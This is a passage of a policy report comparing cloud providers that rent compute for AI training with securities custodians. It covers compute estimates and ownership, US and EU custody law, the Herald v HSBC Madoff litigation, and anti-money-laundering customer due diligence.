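# Duties of cloud compute providers for AI training runs whose purposes they cannot observe

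## Why compare a cloud provider with a securities custodian?

Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres to customers who run their own software on it. Their customers include the developers of some of the most capable AI models. A provider knows who pays and how heavily its machines are used, but usually knows much less about what the customer is making. Securities custodians, the banks that hold shares and bonds for other people, have long been in a comparable position. They work under rules that settle who must check whom and who pays when something goes wrong.

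A customer might rent 20,000 AI chips from a cloud provider for five months. The provider would sign a contract, send invoices and see the chips running near full load day and night. The customer might be training a model to design antibodies, a chatbot for an insurer, or a system meant to break into power grids. The invoices would be identical in all three cases, and the load might be similar.

### What the customer rents

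An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets these parameters. The developer's software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce that error, and repeats this with the next batch. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model among the most capable of its day. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and it can run on the same chips as training.

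The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, the number of single arithmetic operations that the chips carry out from start to finish. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for every fragment of text: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. The size of the imagined run follows from its hardware. Nvidia's H100, the chip that analysts use as a yardstick, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Suppose the run achieves 40% of that. Five months are about 13 million seconds, so:

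20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 1.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

That would train a model of a trillion parameters on some 17 trillion fragments of text. The estimate is rough because converting the chip-hours on an invoice to FLOP requires a utilisation rate that the invoice does not contain. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) adds that computing power is less interchangeable than the unit implies, since hardware that excels at one task may do much worse at another.

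The customer buys infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is rented processing, storage and networking on which the customer decides what software runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of providers as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, leaves out companies that sell access to ready-made models. The exclusion makes sense here too, because a company that sells access to a finished chatbot knows which model it is running, while an IaaS provider lacks that knowledge to begin with because the customer chooses what to run.

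Several firms may stand between the chip and the AI developer. A chip seller such as Nvidia supplies the hardware's owner. The owner is often the cloud provider, though data-centre developers and outside investors sometimes share ownership through a joint venture, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power. The provider then rents capacity to a developer, or to a reseller that rents it on to its own customers. Large companies also resell capacity. Microsoft, for example, rents some from "neoclouds", younger firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, and rents it on to its own customers. The neocloud then has a contract with Microsoft but may have no dealings with the company whose software is running on its machines.

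### Who rents and who owns

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are part of companies that own enormous amounts of hardware, and SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, mostly uses data centres that it owns. The estimates below, in H100-equivalents, come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the details of the suppliers come from its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) counts a chip that can perform 2.3 times as many operations as an H100 as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

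| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents, median) | 90% interval | Source of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, with later deals with Google and Amazon |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rents, mainly from Amazon and Google; in 2026 also from CoreWeave and SpaceXAI |
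| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly parent company; Meta also rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own; in 2026 its parent also rents capacity out |

On these medians, OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under half of the five developers' compute. A duty that applied only when a provider served an outside customer would therefore not cover roughly half of the computing power at the frontier. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage internal. The custody comparison helps less with in-house use, because the firm that owns the chips is also the one training on them.

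Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Rules for providers would therefore reach most of the hardware through a few firms, far fewer than the banks that financial regulators supervise.

Some of those firms also own part of their customers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock, according to the final prospectus as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least about $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026) reports a further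 minimum of $44.9 billion for Microsoft, which Anthropic also names as an investor. Amazon also owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, for which it paid $50 billion, according to a July 2026 Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

A cloud provider may own a seventh of its customer, whereas a custodian bank does not ordinarily hold such a stake in the fund whose securities it keeps. Shareholding gives the provider further ways to learn about its customer, and Anthropic has warned investors that the cloud companies may gain insight into its operations. It also gives the provider a reason to overlook problems, since Amazon or Google would lose rental income and see its Anthropic shares fall in value if it cut Anthropic off.

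If the customer with 20,000 chips is using H100s, OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was nearly ninety times as large. The order is about one part in 800 of the 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI uses as its reference estimate of the world's working supply. Newspapers don't write about such a customer, and its provider probably owns none of its shares. But 20,000 to 40,000 chips is roughly enough for one training run on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, since Epoch AI estimates that a million H100-equivalents could support dozens of such runs at once. A provider's ignorance of a customer's purpose is likely to matter most when the customer can afford a serious training run but isn't known by reputation.

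### The custody chain

Most shares today are ledger entries, and the investor's own name seldom appears in the top-level record. Suppose a saver in Canada puts money into a fund that buys shares in a Japanese carmaker. The fund appoints a custodian, a bank or similar firm that holds securities for clients, keeps the records and carries out instructions. The custodian may have no direct access to the Japanese market, so it delegates the holding to a subcustodian, here a bank in Tokyo. That bank has an account at Japan's central securities depository, which keeps the top-level record of each issue and moves securities between accounts when a trade settles.

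The Tokyo bank will often hold the shares in an omnibus account, a single account in the custodian's name that pools the assets of many clients, so the bank sees only the total. It knows the custodian well, but may never have heard of the fund and has almost certainly never heard of the saver. The arrangement is much the same with Microsoft in the custodian's place and a neocloud in the Tokyo bank's. The neocloud has the physical machines but deals with Microsoft, another intermediary, and the user is at least one contract further away.

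### Identity, activity and purpose

"The provider does not know what its customer is doing" can mean at least three things, and people often switch between them when arguing about cloud providers. A provider may not know who the customer is (identity), what kind of job is running (activity), or what the job is for (purpose).

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking require a firm to identify a customer, verify the identity, and understand the relationship before and during service. A cloud provider with a direct contract can do much of this from documents, without inspecting the customer's software. A reseller makes this harder, as an omnibus account does for a custodian, because the provider can verify the reseller thoroughly and still know nothing about the reseller's customers.

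Activity concerns what passes through the intermediary. A custodian sees securities arriving and leaving against payment. A cloud provider sees the load on its machines, and Heim and colleagues argue that the billing and technical data providers already collect would probably let them tell large-scale training from inference and measure how much compute each job uses. Their caution is warranted because a large developer's cluster runs several kinds of work at once. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic treats its computing power as a single pool for training, research and serving customers, and that serving customers accounted for less than a third of its $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than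 final training runs. Invoices are a poor guide to how a customer uses compute, especially under a minimum-spend contract, where the customer owes the money even if the chips stand idle.

Purpose is harder to determine. Heim and colleagues write that a provider cannot currently verify what sort of data a customer is training on, or whether the customer has run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. Even full access might not reveal how a model will be used, because a developer can train a general-purpose model with no single use in mind, and someone the developer has never met may later misuse it. Banks have a somewhat easier task. A bank looking for laundered money mostly wants to know where the money came from, which can in principle be established because it has already happened, whereas what a model will do depends partly on decisions that nobody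 has made yet.

### Duties to the client and duties to the public

The word "custody" covers different kinds of obligations. A custodian owes its client a duty to keep the assets safe, maintain accurate records, follow instructions and meet a standard of care, the level of diligence below which it is liable for a loss. A client who loses securities can sue under the contract, which gives the custodian a reason to be careful.

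The same bank also has a duty to the public not to serve criminals. It has to vet its clients, watch for suspicious dealings and report them to the authorities. Clients do not ask for this service, and some would pay to avoid it. Careless vetting may never cost an honest client any money, so contracts alone are unlikely to ensure that banks vet properly, and legislators have had to require it. This duty can also conflict with the bank's duty to its clients, who expect confidentiality, because the state expects the bank to monitor them and sometimes report what it finds.

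Heim and colleagues describe compute providers as "custodians of sensitive data and AI-related IP", meaning that providers should protect developers' models from theft. This is mainly a duty to the client, although they also treat it as a public good because a stolen model could do harm in other hands. A provider could protect a customer's model well without knowing whether anyone should be helping that customer. Heim and colleagues also propose that providers serve the public by keeping records of who uses how much compute, verifying customers and their activities, and in some cases refusing service to those who break the rules. Providers would often keep these records private until an authority had legal grounds to request them, and would report routinely only in cases such as very large training runs.

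Finance is only one possible model for those public roles. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding under aviation security law, and some governments make telephone and internet companies retain data on their customers' activities. Custody is a closer match because one intermediary holds assets for another in a chain that hides the end client, and because the same firm has both sorts of duty.

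Unlike a custodian, which keeps an existing asset and must be able to return it, a cloud provider runs the machines that create the model. This gives the provider a larger part in whatever the model later does, and arguably a stronger reason to ask questions before training begins. But the provider has no past transactions in the finished model to examine, and the more closely it inspects the training, the more it intrudes on secrets it has promised to protect.

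The question is which of a custodian's duties, if any, the law should place on cloud providers. For the customer with 20,000 chips, the rules would have to specify whether the provider must find out who is behind the order, identify the kind of job running, or ask what the job is for. They would also have to specify whom the provider should tell if the answers look wrong, and who bears any losses if it never asked.

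## How do custodians and subcustodians divide responsibility for assets?

Custody law determines who chooses a subcustodian, who monitors it and who pays if it loses the assets. Nearly all of these rules apply regardless of why the client owns the assets. US law leaves much of the division of responsibility to contract but sets minimum terms for registered investment funds. European law puts most of the loss on the fund's main custodian, even when a subcustodian made the mistake.

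### Choosing and checking a foreign subcustodian

Suppose the fund with the Japanese car shares is a US fund registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's securities markets. The SEC's *Custody of investment company assets outside the United States* (2022), usually called Rule 17f-5, sets the conditions on which the fund may leave the shares with a bank in Tokyo.

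A fund's board of directors is its "foreign custody manager" unless it delegates the job to the fund's investment adviser, its officers, a US bank or a regulated foreign bank. The board must first decide that relying on the delegate is reasonable. The delegate must agree to take at least as much care as a person responsible for safekeeping the assets would. It must also report to the board in writing when it places assets with a particular custodian and when the arrangements change materially. The board can therefore let a US bank that is already the fund's custodian choose its own subcustodians, but the board remains responsible for deciding whether the bank can be trusted with that choice.

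The manager can pick only a foreign bank or trust company that its home government regulates, or a majority-owned foreign subsidiary of a US bank or bank-holding company. It must then determine that the assets will receive reasonable care, "based on the standards applicable to custodians in the relevant market". The Tokyo bank therefore has to meet the standards for custodians in Japan, and a bank in a country with looser standards would have to meet a lower one.

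Rule 17f-5 names four factors for the manager to weigh:

- the foreign bank's practices and internal controls, including how it keeps records, protects data and guards any paper certificates;
- whether it has the financial strength to provide reasonable care;
- its general reputation and standing;
- whether the fund could sue it and enforce a judgment, for instance because it has an office in the United States or has agreed to accept legal papers there.

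All four factors concern the bank that will hold the shares, not the fund's reasons for buying them. The manager also has to consider anything else relevant to safekeeping. The SEC had earlier amended the rule to give funds more flexibility in managing foreign custody while keeping the assets safe, as it explained in *Custody of Investment Company Assets Outside the United States* (1997).

The manager also needs a written contract with the foreign bank, containing six kinds of protection. One is an indemnity, insurance or a mix of the two that adequately protects the fund against loss of the assets. Another bars the bank and its creditors from having a lien or other claim on the assets, except for unpaid custody charges. A third lets the fund transfer ownership freely without paying anything beyond those charges. If the Tokyo bank failed, its creditors could not sell the fund's shares to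 recover what the bank owed them. Cash is an exception because a bank deposit is a debt of the bank, and Rule 17f-5 accepts that creditors may have rights in it under insolvency law.

The remaining terms cover records and reporting. Adequate records must identify the assets as the fund's or as held by a third party for the fund's benefit. The third-party wording allows for omnibus accounts. The fund's independent accountants must have access to those records or receive confirmation of their contents. The fund must get periodic reports, including notice of transfers into or out of the account. The manager may accept different terms if it determines that, as a whole, they protect the assets at least as well.

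Once the assets are in place, the manager must have a system for monitoring whether the foreign bank is still suitable and is performing the contract. If the arrangement stops meeting the rule's requirements, the fund must withdraw the assets as soon as reasonably practicable.

Rule 17f-5 does not require the US custodian to replace shares that the Tokyo bank loses. The fund can claim on the indemnity or insurance. It may also have a claim against a delegate that chose or monitored the bank badly, because the delegate agreed to take reasonable care. The fund's contract with its custodian may give it other rights. But if the custodian chose the bank well and monitored it diligently, it has met the rule's requirements, and unless the contract provides otherwise, the fund bears any loss it cannot recover from the subcustodian or an insurer.

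The Tokyo bank in turn keeps the shares at Japan's central securities depository. There is seldom a choice of depository, since a market usually has one main depository for its shares. In 2000, the SEC's *Custody of Investment Company Assets Outside the United States* introduced Rule 17f-7 to cover this arrangement. The SEC (2022) requires "reasonable safeguards" against the risks of keeping assets at a foreign depository. Most of the work falls to the "primary custodian", which the SEC's *Rule 17f-7* defines as the bank that contracts directly with the fund for foreign custody. That bank must give the fund or its adviser an analysis of the depository's custody risks, keep monitoring them and promptly report any material change.

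Rule 17f-5 covers the fund's use of the Tokyo bank, and Rule 17f-7 covers the Tokyo bank's use of the depository. Somebody therefore still assesses a bank several steps from the saver.

### What a US custodian owes its client

The SEC's custody rules cover registered funds. More generally, a custodian's duties to its clients come from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model commercial law that US states enact. Article 8, which deals with securities, calls a custodian or broker a "securities intermediary" and a client's instruction to transfer securities an "entitlement order".

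Section 8-504 requires a custodian to obtain and keep enough of each security to match what its clients' accounts show. If a thousand clients together have 50,000 shares of the carmaker, the custodian must have 50,000 shares. It may hold them itself or through other intermediaries, and it need not set aside particular shares for particular clients. The drafters explain in their official comment, which the D.C. Council publishes with the District's version of the law, that securities firms keep their holdings in interchangeable form and in several places, so nobody could say which shares belonged to which client. The custodian also may not pledge the securities it needs for its clients as collateral for its own borrowing unless the clients have agreed.

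A custodian satisfies this duty by doing what it and the client agreed. If they agreed nothing on the point, it must exercise due care by reasonable commercial standards. The New York State Senate sets out that state's version of this rule.

The agreement can set a standard lower than due care. The drafters give the example of foreign custody, where a US firm may have little choice of, or control over, the intermediaries it has to hold the securities through. US firms therefore commonly disclaim responsibility for the risk. The code's general duty of good faith limits these disclaimers, so a firm could not offer an ordinary custody account and then disclaim all responsibility for keeping the securities safe.

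Where due care applies, it covers both the custodian's own operations and its choice of other intermediaries. The care required depends on factors such as the value of the property and the customs of the business. Under Section 8-509, a firm that complies with the corresponding regulations also meets its duty under the code.

This arrangement suits a large pension fund better than a small saver. The pension fund can negotiate who bears the risk in each country, and may accept more of it for a lower fee, while the saver signs the standard terms. Rule 17f-5 partly offsets this disadvantage for registered funds by requiring the contract with the foreign bank to include an indemnity or insurance.

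### Acting on an instruction without knowing the reason

A client who holds securities through a custodian expects to sell them quickly, so Section 8-507 obliges the custodian to carry out the client's transfer orders. The official comment, in the D.C. Council edition, treats this duty as inherent in the relationship and adds that the custodian is liable if it transfers securities on an ineffective order. The custodian therefore has good reason to check that the order came from someone with authority to give it, but it has no corresponding duty to find out what the order is for.

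Section 8-115 covers cases where the client may have been wronging someone else. A custodian that transfers an asset on an effective order "is not liable to a person having an adverse claim" to it, subject to exceptions (North Carolina General Assembly, *Securities intermediary and others not liable to adverse claimant*).

The drafters illustrate this with a married couple. Mary Roe tells her broker to sell 100 shares from her account. Her husband John has already told the broker that the shares are partly his and that it must not trade for her. The broker may sell them anyway. If John is right, he can pursue Mary, but he cannot recover from the broker for following her instruction.

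The comment, as the D.C. Council prints it, gives several reasons for protecting a firm that had been warned. Markets depend on firms acting promptly. A firm that had to judge between Mary and John would risk liability to whichever one it wrongly decided against, and it has no good way to settle a dispute about marital property. The drafters also compare the firm to a postal service that delivers a stolen parcel. The owner can recover the parcel from the recipient, but general tort law protects the carrier because it acted on its customer's instructions.

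The firm loses this protection in three situations. The first is when a court has served the firm itself with an order forbidding the transfer, and the firm has had a reasonable opportunity to act on it. Showing the firm a copy of an order against the client is not enough. The second is when the firm colluded with the client in violating someone's rights. Collusion requires knowing that the client was acting wrongfully, but that knowledge alone does not establish it, because the drafters wanted a test close to the one for aiding and abetting a civil wrong. They wrote that "It is not the role of the record-keeper to police" whether transactions are appropriate. The third involves stolen paper certificates. A broker or custodian that receives one from its customer and sells it loses protection if it had notice of the rival claim, because in this case the drafters wanted firms to guard against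 passing on stolen property.

The same principle limits responsibility along a chain of intermediaries. In another of the comment's examples, a broker called Able & Co. tells a clearing corporation to transfer 50,000 shares out of Able's account. Able, which should have held the shares for its customers, keeps the proceeds and becomes insolvent. The customers cannot recover from the clearing corporation. The corporation is protected, even if it knew of their claim, because Able was its client and gave an effective instruction. The drafters consider it fundamental to Article 8 that an intermediary owes duties only to its own account holders.

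Under these rules, each firm can operate without knowing the purpose of a transaction, as long as it knows its own client, the quantity of securities in the account and whether an instruction is effective. The rules are harsh on people further down the chain, who have to rely on their own intermediary being honest and solvent. Section 8-115 protects a custodian only against private claims to the securities, so the custodian must still comply with the separate laws on identifying clients and observing sanctions.

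### The European duty to return lost assets

European fund law has a different rule on who pays. The Alternative Investment Fund Managers Directive (AIFMD) of 2011 covers managers of hedge funds, private equity funds and other funds sold mainly to professional investors. Funds for the general public come under the directive on undertakings for collective investment in transferable securities (UCITS), which a 2014 revision, UCITS V, brought largely into line with the AIFMD. Both directives require a fund to have a single depositary, a custodian with additional duties to the fund and its investors.

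If a financial instrument in custody is lost, Article 21 of the AIFMD requires the depositary to return one of identical type, or the corresponding amount of money, without undue delay. Article 24 of the UCITS directive, as amended by UCITS V, imposes the same duty. The duty applies even if a subcustodian lost the instrument, and the fund need not prove that anyone was careless. The depositary avoids liability only if it proves that the loss resulted from an external event beyond its reasonable control and that it could not have avoided the consequences despite all reasonable efforts.

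The European Commission defined this defence for the AIFMD in a 2013 regulation. Natural disasters, wars, and new laws or court orders affecting the securities may count as external events, but accounting errors, operational failures and fraud at the depositary or its subcustodian do not. The regulation also treats an instrument as lost if the fund's supposed ownership never existed, so a depositary cannot defend itself by showing that a dishonest subcustodian never bought the shares.

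If an employee of a fund's subcustodian steals $10 million of the fund's shares, a European depositary has to replace the shares or pay their value, and can then try to recover the money from the subcustodian. A US fund would usually try first to recover the money from the subcustodian and its insurer. It would need a further ground to recover from its main custodian, such as careless selection of the subcustodian or a promise in their contract.

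The AIFMD allows a depositary to pass this liability to the subcustodian by contract, but the depositary has to prove that it met several conditions:

- It met the directive's requirements for delegation. These include an objective reason for delegating, due skill, care and diligence in selecting the subcustodian, and continuing review afterwards.
- Its written contract with the subcustodian expressly transfers the liability and lets the fund or its manager claim directly, or lets the depositary claim for them.
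- Its written contract with the fund or manager expressly allows the discharge and gives an objective reason for it.

The 2013 regulation keeps such reasons narrow. Examples are a country's law requiring a local custodian, or a manager insisting on investing in a country after the depositary has warned of the increased risk. The directive has a separate exception, with extra conditions about informing investors, for countries that require local custody but have no local firm that meets the directive's standards. Funds for the general public have stronger protection, because Article 24 of the UCITS directive voids any agreement that excludes or limits the depositary's liability.

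The argument for this near-strict liability is that the depositary can inspect a subcustodian, bargain with it and refuse to use it, whereas an investor may not know its name. A depositary that must replace lost assets also has a reason to keep checking after the contract is signed. But this liability also makes the depositary something like an insurer, and clients pay for the insurance through fees. Even a careful depositary may have to pay for a crime it could not have detected, so it may avoid countries where custody is risky. This objection is weaker where the depositary has more control because several good subcustodians compete for its business, and strongest where local law leaves only one.

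A depositary also has oversight duties that it cannot delegate. It must ensure that the issue, redemption and valuation of the fund's units follow the law and the fund's rules. It must carry out the manager's instructions unless they conflict with either. This goes further than section 8-115 of the UCC. If a fund's rules forbid it to buy shares in unlisted companies, its depositary must object to an instruction to buy them, but need not find out why the manager wanted them.

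Cash monitoring requires the depositary to know somewhat more about the fund's business. It must ensure that investors' subscription money has arrived and that the fund's cash is in properly opened accounts. The 2013 regulation also requires procedures for spotting significant cash flows, especially any that could be inconsistent with the fund's operations, which the depositary can't recognise without some idea of what the fund normally does.

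### Herald Fund against HSBC

A long-running case in Luxembourg tests how much a custodian owes when the assets never existed. Bernard Madoff's New York firm reported profits from trading securities, but he was paying earlier investors with later investors' money. After his arrest in 2008, funds that had invested with him found that the holdings on their statements were fictitious.

Herald Fund SPC, a Cayman Islands fund that invested with Bernard Madoff, had HSBC Securities Services Luxembourg as its custodian. Madoff's firm was supposed to both trade the securities and hold them as subcustodian. A separate subcustodian might have noticed that no shares had arrived, but Madoff's firm invented the trades and also supplied the evidence of the holdings.

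Herald sued in April 2009, according to American Banker's *Madoff Ponzi scheme haunts HSBC, which faces $1 billion hit*. Insurance Journal's *HSBC to Take $1.1 Billion Hit After Luxembourg Court Ruling* (2025) reports that Herald accused HSBC of failing in its duties as a custodian to protect it from the fraud. The suit predates the AIFMD and UCITS V, so the strict liability in those directives does not decide it, but Herald is asking for much the same remedy.

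Its first claim is for restitution of the securities, plus $521 million in cash and interest. Alternatively, it claims damages of $5.6 billion plus interest. Both claims appear in HSBC's *Interim Report 2026* (2026), which leaves the value of the securities for later proceedings. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Credit and investigations* values the securities and cash together at $2.5 billion before interest, which would make the securities worth roughly $2 billion.

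What Herald has to prove depends on which claim it brings. To win damages, it ordinarily has to show that the custodian breached a duty and what loss the breach caused. If it instead seeks restitution, meaning the return of the assets the custodian was supposed to be keeping, in principle it need not show that HSBC knew about the fraud.

In December 2024 the Luxembourg Court of Appeal ordered the HSBC unit to return the equivalent value of the securities and about $500 million in cash, according to The American Bazaar. On 24 October 2025 the Court of Cassation, Luxembourg's highest court, rejected HSBC's appeal over the securities but accepted its appeal over the cash.

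Three days later HSBC announced a provision of $1.1 billion, the amount it set aside in its accounts for the expected cost. Bloomberg Law's *HSBC Takes $1.1 Billion Hit on Madoff Fraud Litigation* (2025) reports that this would lower the bank's main capital ratio by about 0.15 percentage points. A provision is not an admission of liability. This one is a little over half the value of the securities that Il Sole 24 Ore's figure implies, and about a fifth of the alternative damages claim.

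HSBC lost again in July 2026, when the Court of Appeal denied a second appeal over the securities. The bank can still return to the Court of Cassation. The Court of Appeal has to decide how much HSBC may owe. The cash claim has gone back to the District Court, and the damages claim is on hold. HSBC kept the provision at $1.1 billion and warned that the final cost could be significantly different.

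Securities that Madoff never bought are hard to value. The account statements included years of invented profits, so a valuation based on them could be much higher than one based on the cash Herald put in. The result also matters to two other funds, Alpha Prime and Senator. Like Herald, they want the Luxembourg courts to order HSBC companies to return securities, and their alternative damages claims are for $3.3 billion and $1.4 billion respectively.

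HSBC has done better in several US cases about payments that passed through its companies. In September 2025, a bankruptcy court dismissed claims for $324 million of the $508 million that the trustee for Madoff's firm was seeking there. A month earlier, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of $367 million in claims by the Fairfield funds, whose liquidators have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. These suits concern whether an intermediary must return money it received, so they offer little guidance on what a custodian owes for missing assets.

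More than 17 years after suing, Herald still has no final award. A custodian that must return lost assets has a strong reason to check who is really holding its clients' assets, but that duty doesn't guarantee prompt compensation when the parties dispute what was in custody and what it was worth.

### Which duties require knowledge of purpose?

Most of the duties concern the assets, the intermediary or the instruction. The European oversight and cash duties require more knowledge of the client, but not a full account of its motives.

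| Duty | Who bears it | Does it need knowledge of the client's purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Select a suitable foreign subcustodian and agree a protective contract (Rule 17f-5) | Fund's board or its delegate | No. It needs knowledge of the subcustodian. |
| Monitor the subcustodian (Rule 17f-5) | Fund's board or its delegate; the fund must withdraw assets if the arrangement no longer qualifies | No |
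| Analyse and monitor a foreign depository's risks (Rule 17f-7) | Primary custodian | No |
| Keep enough securities to match clients' accounts (UCC 8-504) | Each intermediary, towards its own clients | No |
| Carry out effective instructions (UCC 8-507, with protection under 8-115) | Each intermediary, towards its own clients | No, but an intermediary that colludes in wrongdoing loses protection. |
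| Return lost instruments or their value (AIFMD Article 21, UCITS Article 24) | Depositary, even when a subcustodian lost them | No |
| Check instructions against the law and the fund's rules (AIFMD and UCITS) | Depositary | Partly. It needs the fund's rules, but not the manager's motives. |
| Monitor the fund's cash (AIFMD and UCITS) | Depositary | Partly. It needs to know what is normal for the fund. |

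## What must a custodian find out about its clients?

Anti-money-laundering law goes further than custody law. When a custodian opens an account, it must understand why the client wants it, and it must then keep checking whether the client's activity fits that explanation. It does not have to know the reason for each trade, which is usually what people have in mind when they say that finance ignores purpose.

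The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that works against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its Recommendations bind banks only through national law, and FATF expects countries to implement them through measures suited to their own circumstances (FATF, 2012, last updated June 2026).

### The purpose of an account

FATF's *Recommendation 10*, as published by its Caribbean counterpart, CFATF, covers customer due diligence (know-your-customer checks). It requires firms to understand "the purpose and intended nature of the business relationship". They must then scrutinise transactions for consistency with what they know about the customer, its business and its risks.

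The United States has a similar requirement. In 2016 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that administers US anti-money-laundering law, issued a customer due diligence rule for banks, securities brokers, mutual funds and some futures firms. The rule requires them to understand the nature and purpose of each customer relationship well enough to develop a risk profile. FinCEN accepted that the purpose may be obvious from the type of account, so a bank does not have to question someone who wants to deposit a salary.

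Suppose a pension fund tells a custodian that it wants to hold Japanese shares for the long term. The custodian would expect regular purchases, dividends and occasional sales. It wouldn't ask why the fund bought shares in a particular carmaker. But if the account began receiving blocks of shares in an obscure mining company from strangers and passing them on within days, the custodian would have to ask why, because long-term investment does not explain that pattern.

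### From application to suspicion

A family investment company in Singapore applies for an account with a custodian in New York. The custodian first identifies the company by its name, address and registration number, then verifies them against documents or an independent source such as a company register. The custodian then knows that the company exists, but knows little about who owns or controls it.

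The custodian looks for the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. FinCEN's 2016 rule required firms to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a company and one person with significant responsibility for managing it. If two sisters each own half of a company, the custodian has to identify both. If five siblings each own 20%, none of them reaches the threshold, and the custodian may need to identify only the person who runs the company.

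Requirements are lighter for funds because their investors can be numerous and change often. The 2016 rule exempted investment companies registered with the SEC and funds that certain regulated firms operate or advise. For other pooled funds, it required the custodian to identify a person in control of the fund, but not the investors.

The custodian then builds a risk profile from what it has learned about the client's ownership, business, location and expected use of the account. A politically connected owner, or a business in a country under sanctions, would normally lead to closer checks. CFATF says firms must carry out every element of due diligence but may adjust its extent to the risk. If a firm cannot complete the checks, Recommendation 10 requires it to refuse or end the relationship and consider reporting the customer.

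Custodians monitor an account by comparing its activity with the client's profile. Software usually picks out unusual transactions, and staff look for an explanation. A sudden deposit of $40 million would be unremarkable if the Singapore company had sold a business and told its relationship manager in advance. Without an explanation, the same deposit might be grounds for suspicion. The custodian may also need to find out where the money came from.

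FATF Recommendation 20 requires firms to report their suspicions promptly to a financial intelligence unit, a national agency that receives and analyses such reports. In the United States, a bank must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds, evades reporting rules or has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank ordinarily has 30 days to file after detecting the facts that prompt the report, or up to 60 if it cannot identify a suspect.

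To report a client, a bank needs only grounds for suspicion, not proof of a crime, and investigators decide whether to pursue the case. The bank must not tell the client about the report, because the client might then move the money. US law also protects the bank from civil liability to the client for reporting. These rules partly resolve the conflict between the bank's duty of confidentiality and its duty to the public, because the bank can tell the authorities what it has seen without publishing it or having to prove it.

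### When the client is another bank

These checks become harder when the client acts for clients of its own. Banks commonly use other banks to make payments or hold securities in places where they have no branch. FATF calls the bank providing the service the correspondent and the bank using it the respondent.

FATF's Recommendation 13 governs cross-border correspondent banking, and its interpretive note extends it to similar arrangements for securities transactions. The correspondent must understand the respondent's business and use public information to judge its reputation and the quality of its supervision. It must also assess the respondent's controls against money laundering and get senior management's approval before taking on the respondent. Both banks need to understand which of them is responsible for what.

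None of this requires the correspondent to vet the respondent's customers. FATF's 2016 *Guidance Correspondent Banking Services* says so explicitly because many banks believed they had to "know their customer's customer". FATF had already said the same in a June 2015 statement, as the law firm A&O Shearman notes. According to FATF, this confusion was one reason banks dropped respondents, although some banks dropped them because they were unprofitable.

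FATF limits routine vetting to the respondent, but the correspondent still has to monitor what passes through the account. If a payment looks out of place, the correspondent can ask the respondent for an explanation, which may include information about a particular customer.

"Payable-through" accounts, which a respondent's customers can use directly, are a partial exception. The correspondent must satisfy itself that the respondent has vetted those customers and can provide information about them on request, but Recommendation 13 leaves the vetting itself to the respondent. A reseller's customer who logs directly into a cloud provider's machines is in a somewhat similar position to a payable-through customer.

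US law takes the same general approach. A US bank that opens an account for a foreign bank must consider the foreign bank's business and markets, the purpose and expected activity of the account, the history of the relationship, how the foreign bank is supervised in its home country, and any record of failures to control money laundering. US agencies confirmed in a 2020 fact sheet that there is "no general requirement" to conduct due diligence on the foreign bank's customers (discussed in National Law Review's *Banking Agencies Remind Banks About Correspondent Banking and BSA/AML Compliance*).

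But a bank also has to consider how much it needs to know about its customers' customers to assess risk, report suspicions and comply with sanctions. According to the National Law Review article, many banks have felt this as a duty to know the customer's customer after all. Their complaint is understandable, because a bank that asks too little may later find that its regulator considers the missing information necessary, while asking too much mainly brings extra costs and some lost business.

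### What an omnibus account conceals

Omnibus accounts raise the same difficulty in custody chains. A subcustodian might see 3 million shares in a foreign custodian's account, while the custodian's books show how those shares are divided among 600 clients. The subcustodian ordinarily treats the custodian as its customer. US regulators have accepted this approach for identifying customers and beneficial owners, provided the intermediary meets the conditions in their guidance.

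Pooling clients' assets means the custodian needs fewer accounts. If one client sells shares to another, the custodian can record the sale in its own books without moving anything at the subcustodian. A segregated account for each client costs more but allows the subcustodian to distinguish one client's holdings from another's. Even a segregated account may be in the name of a fund or another bank, so it does not necessarily identify the person who benefits from the assets.

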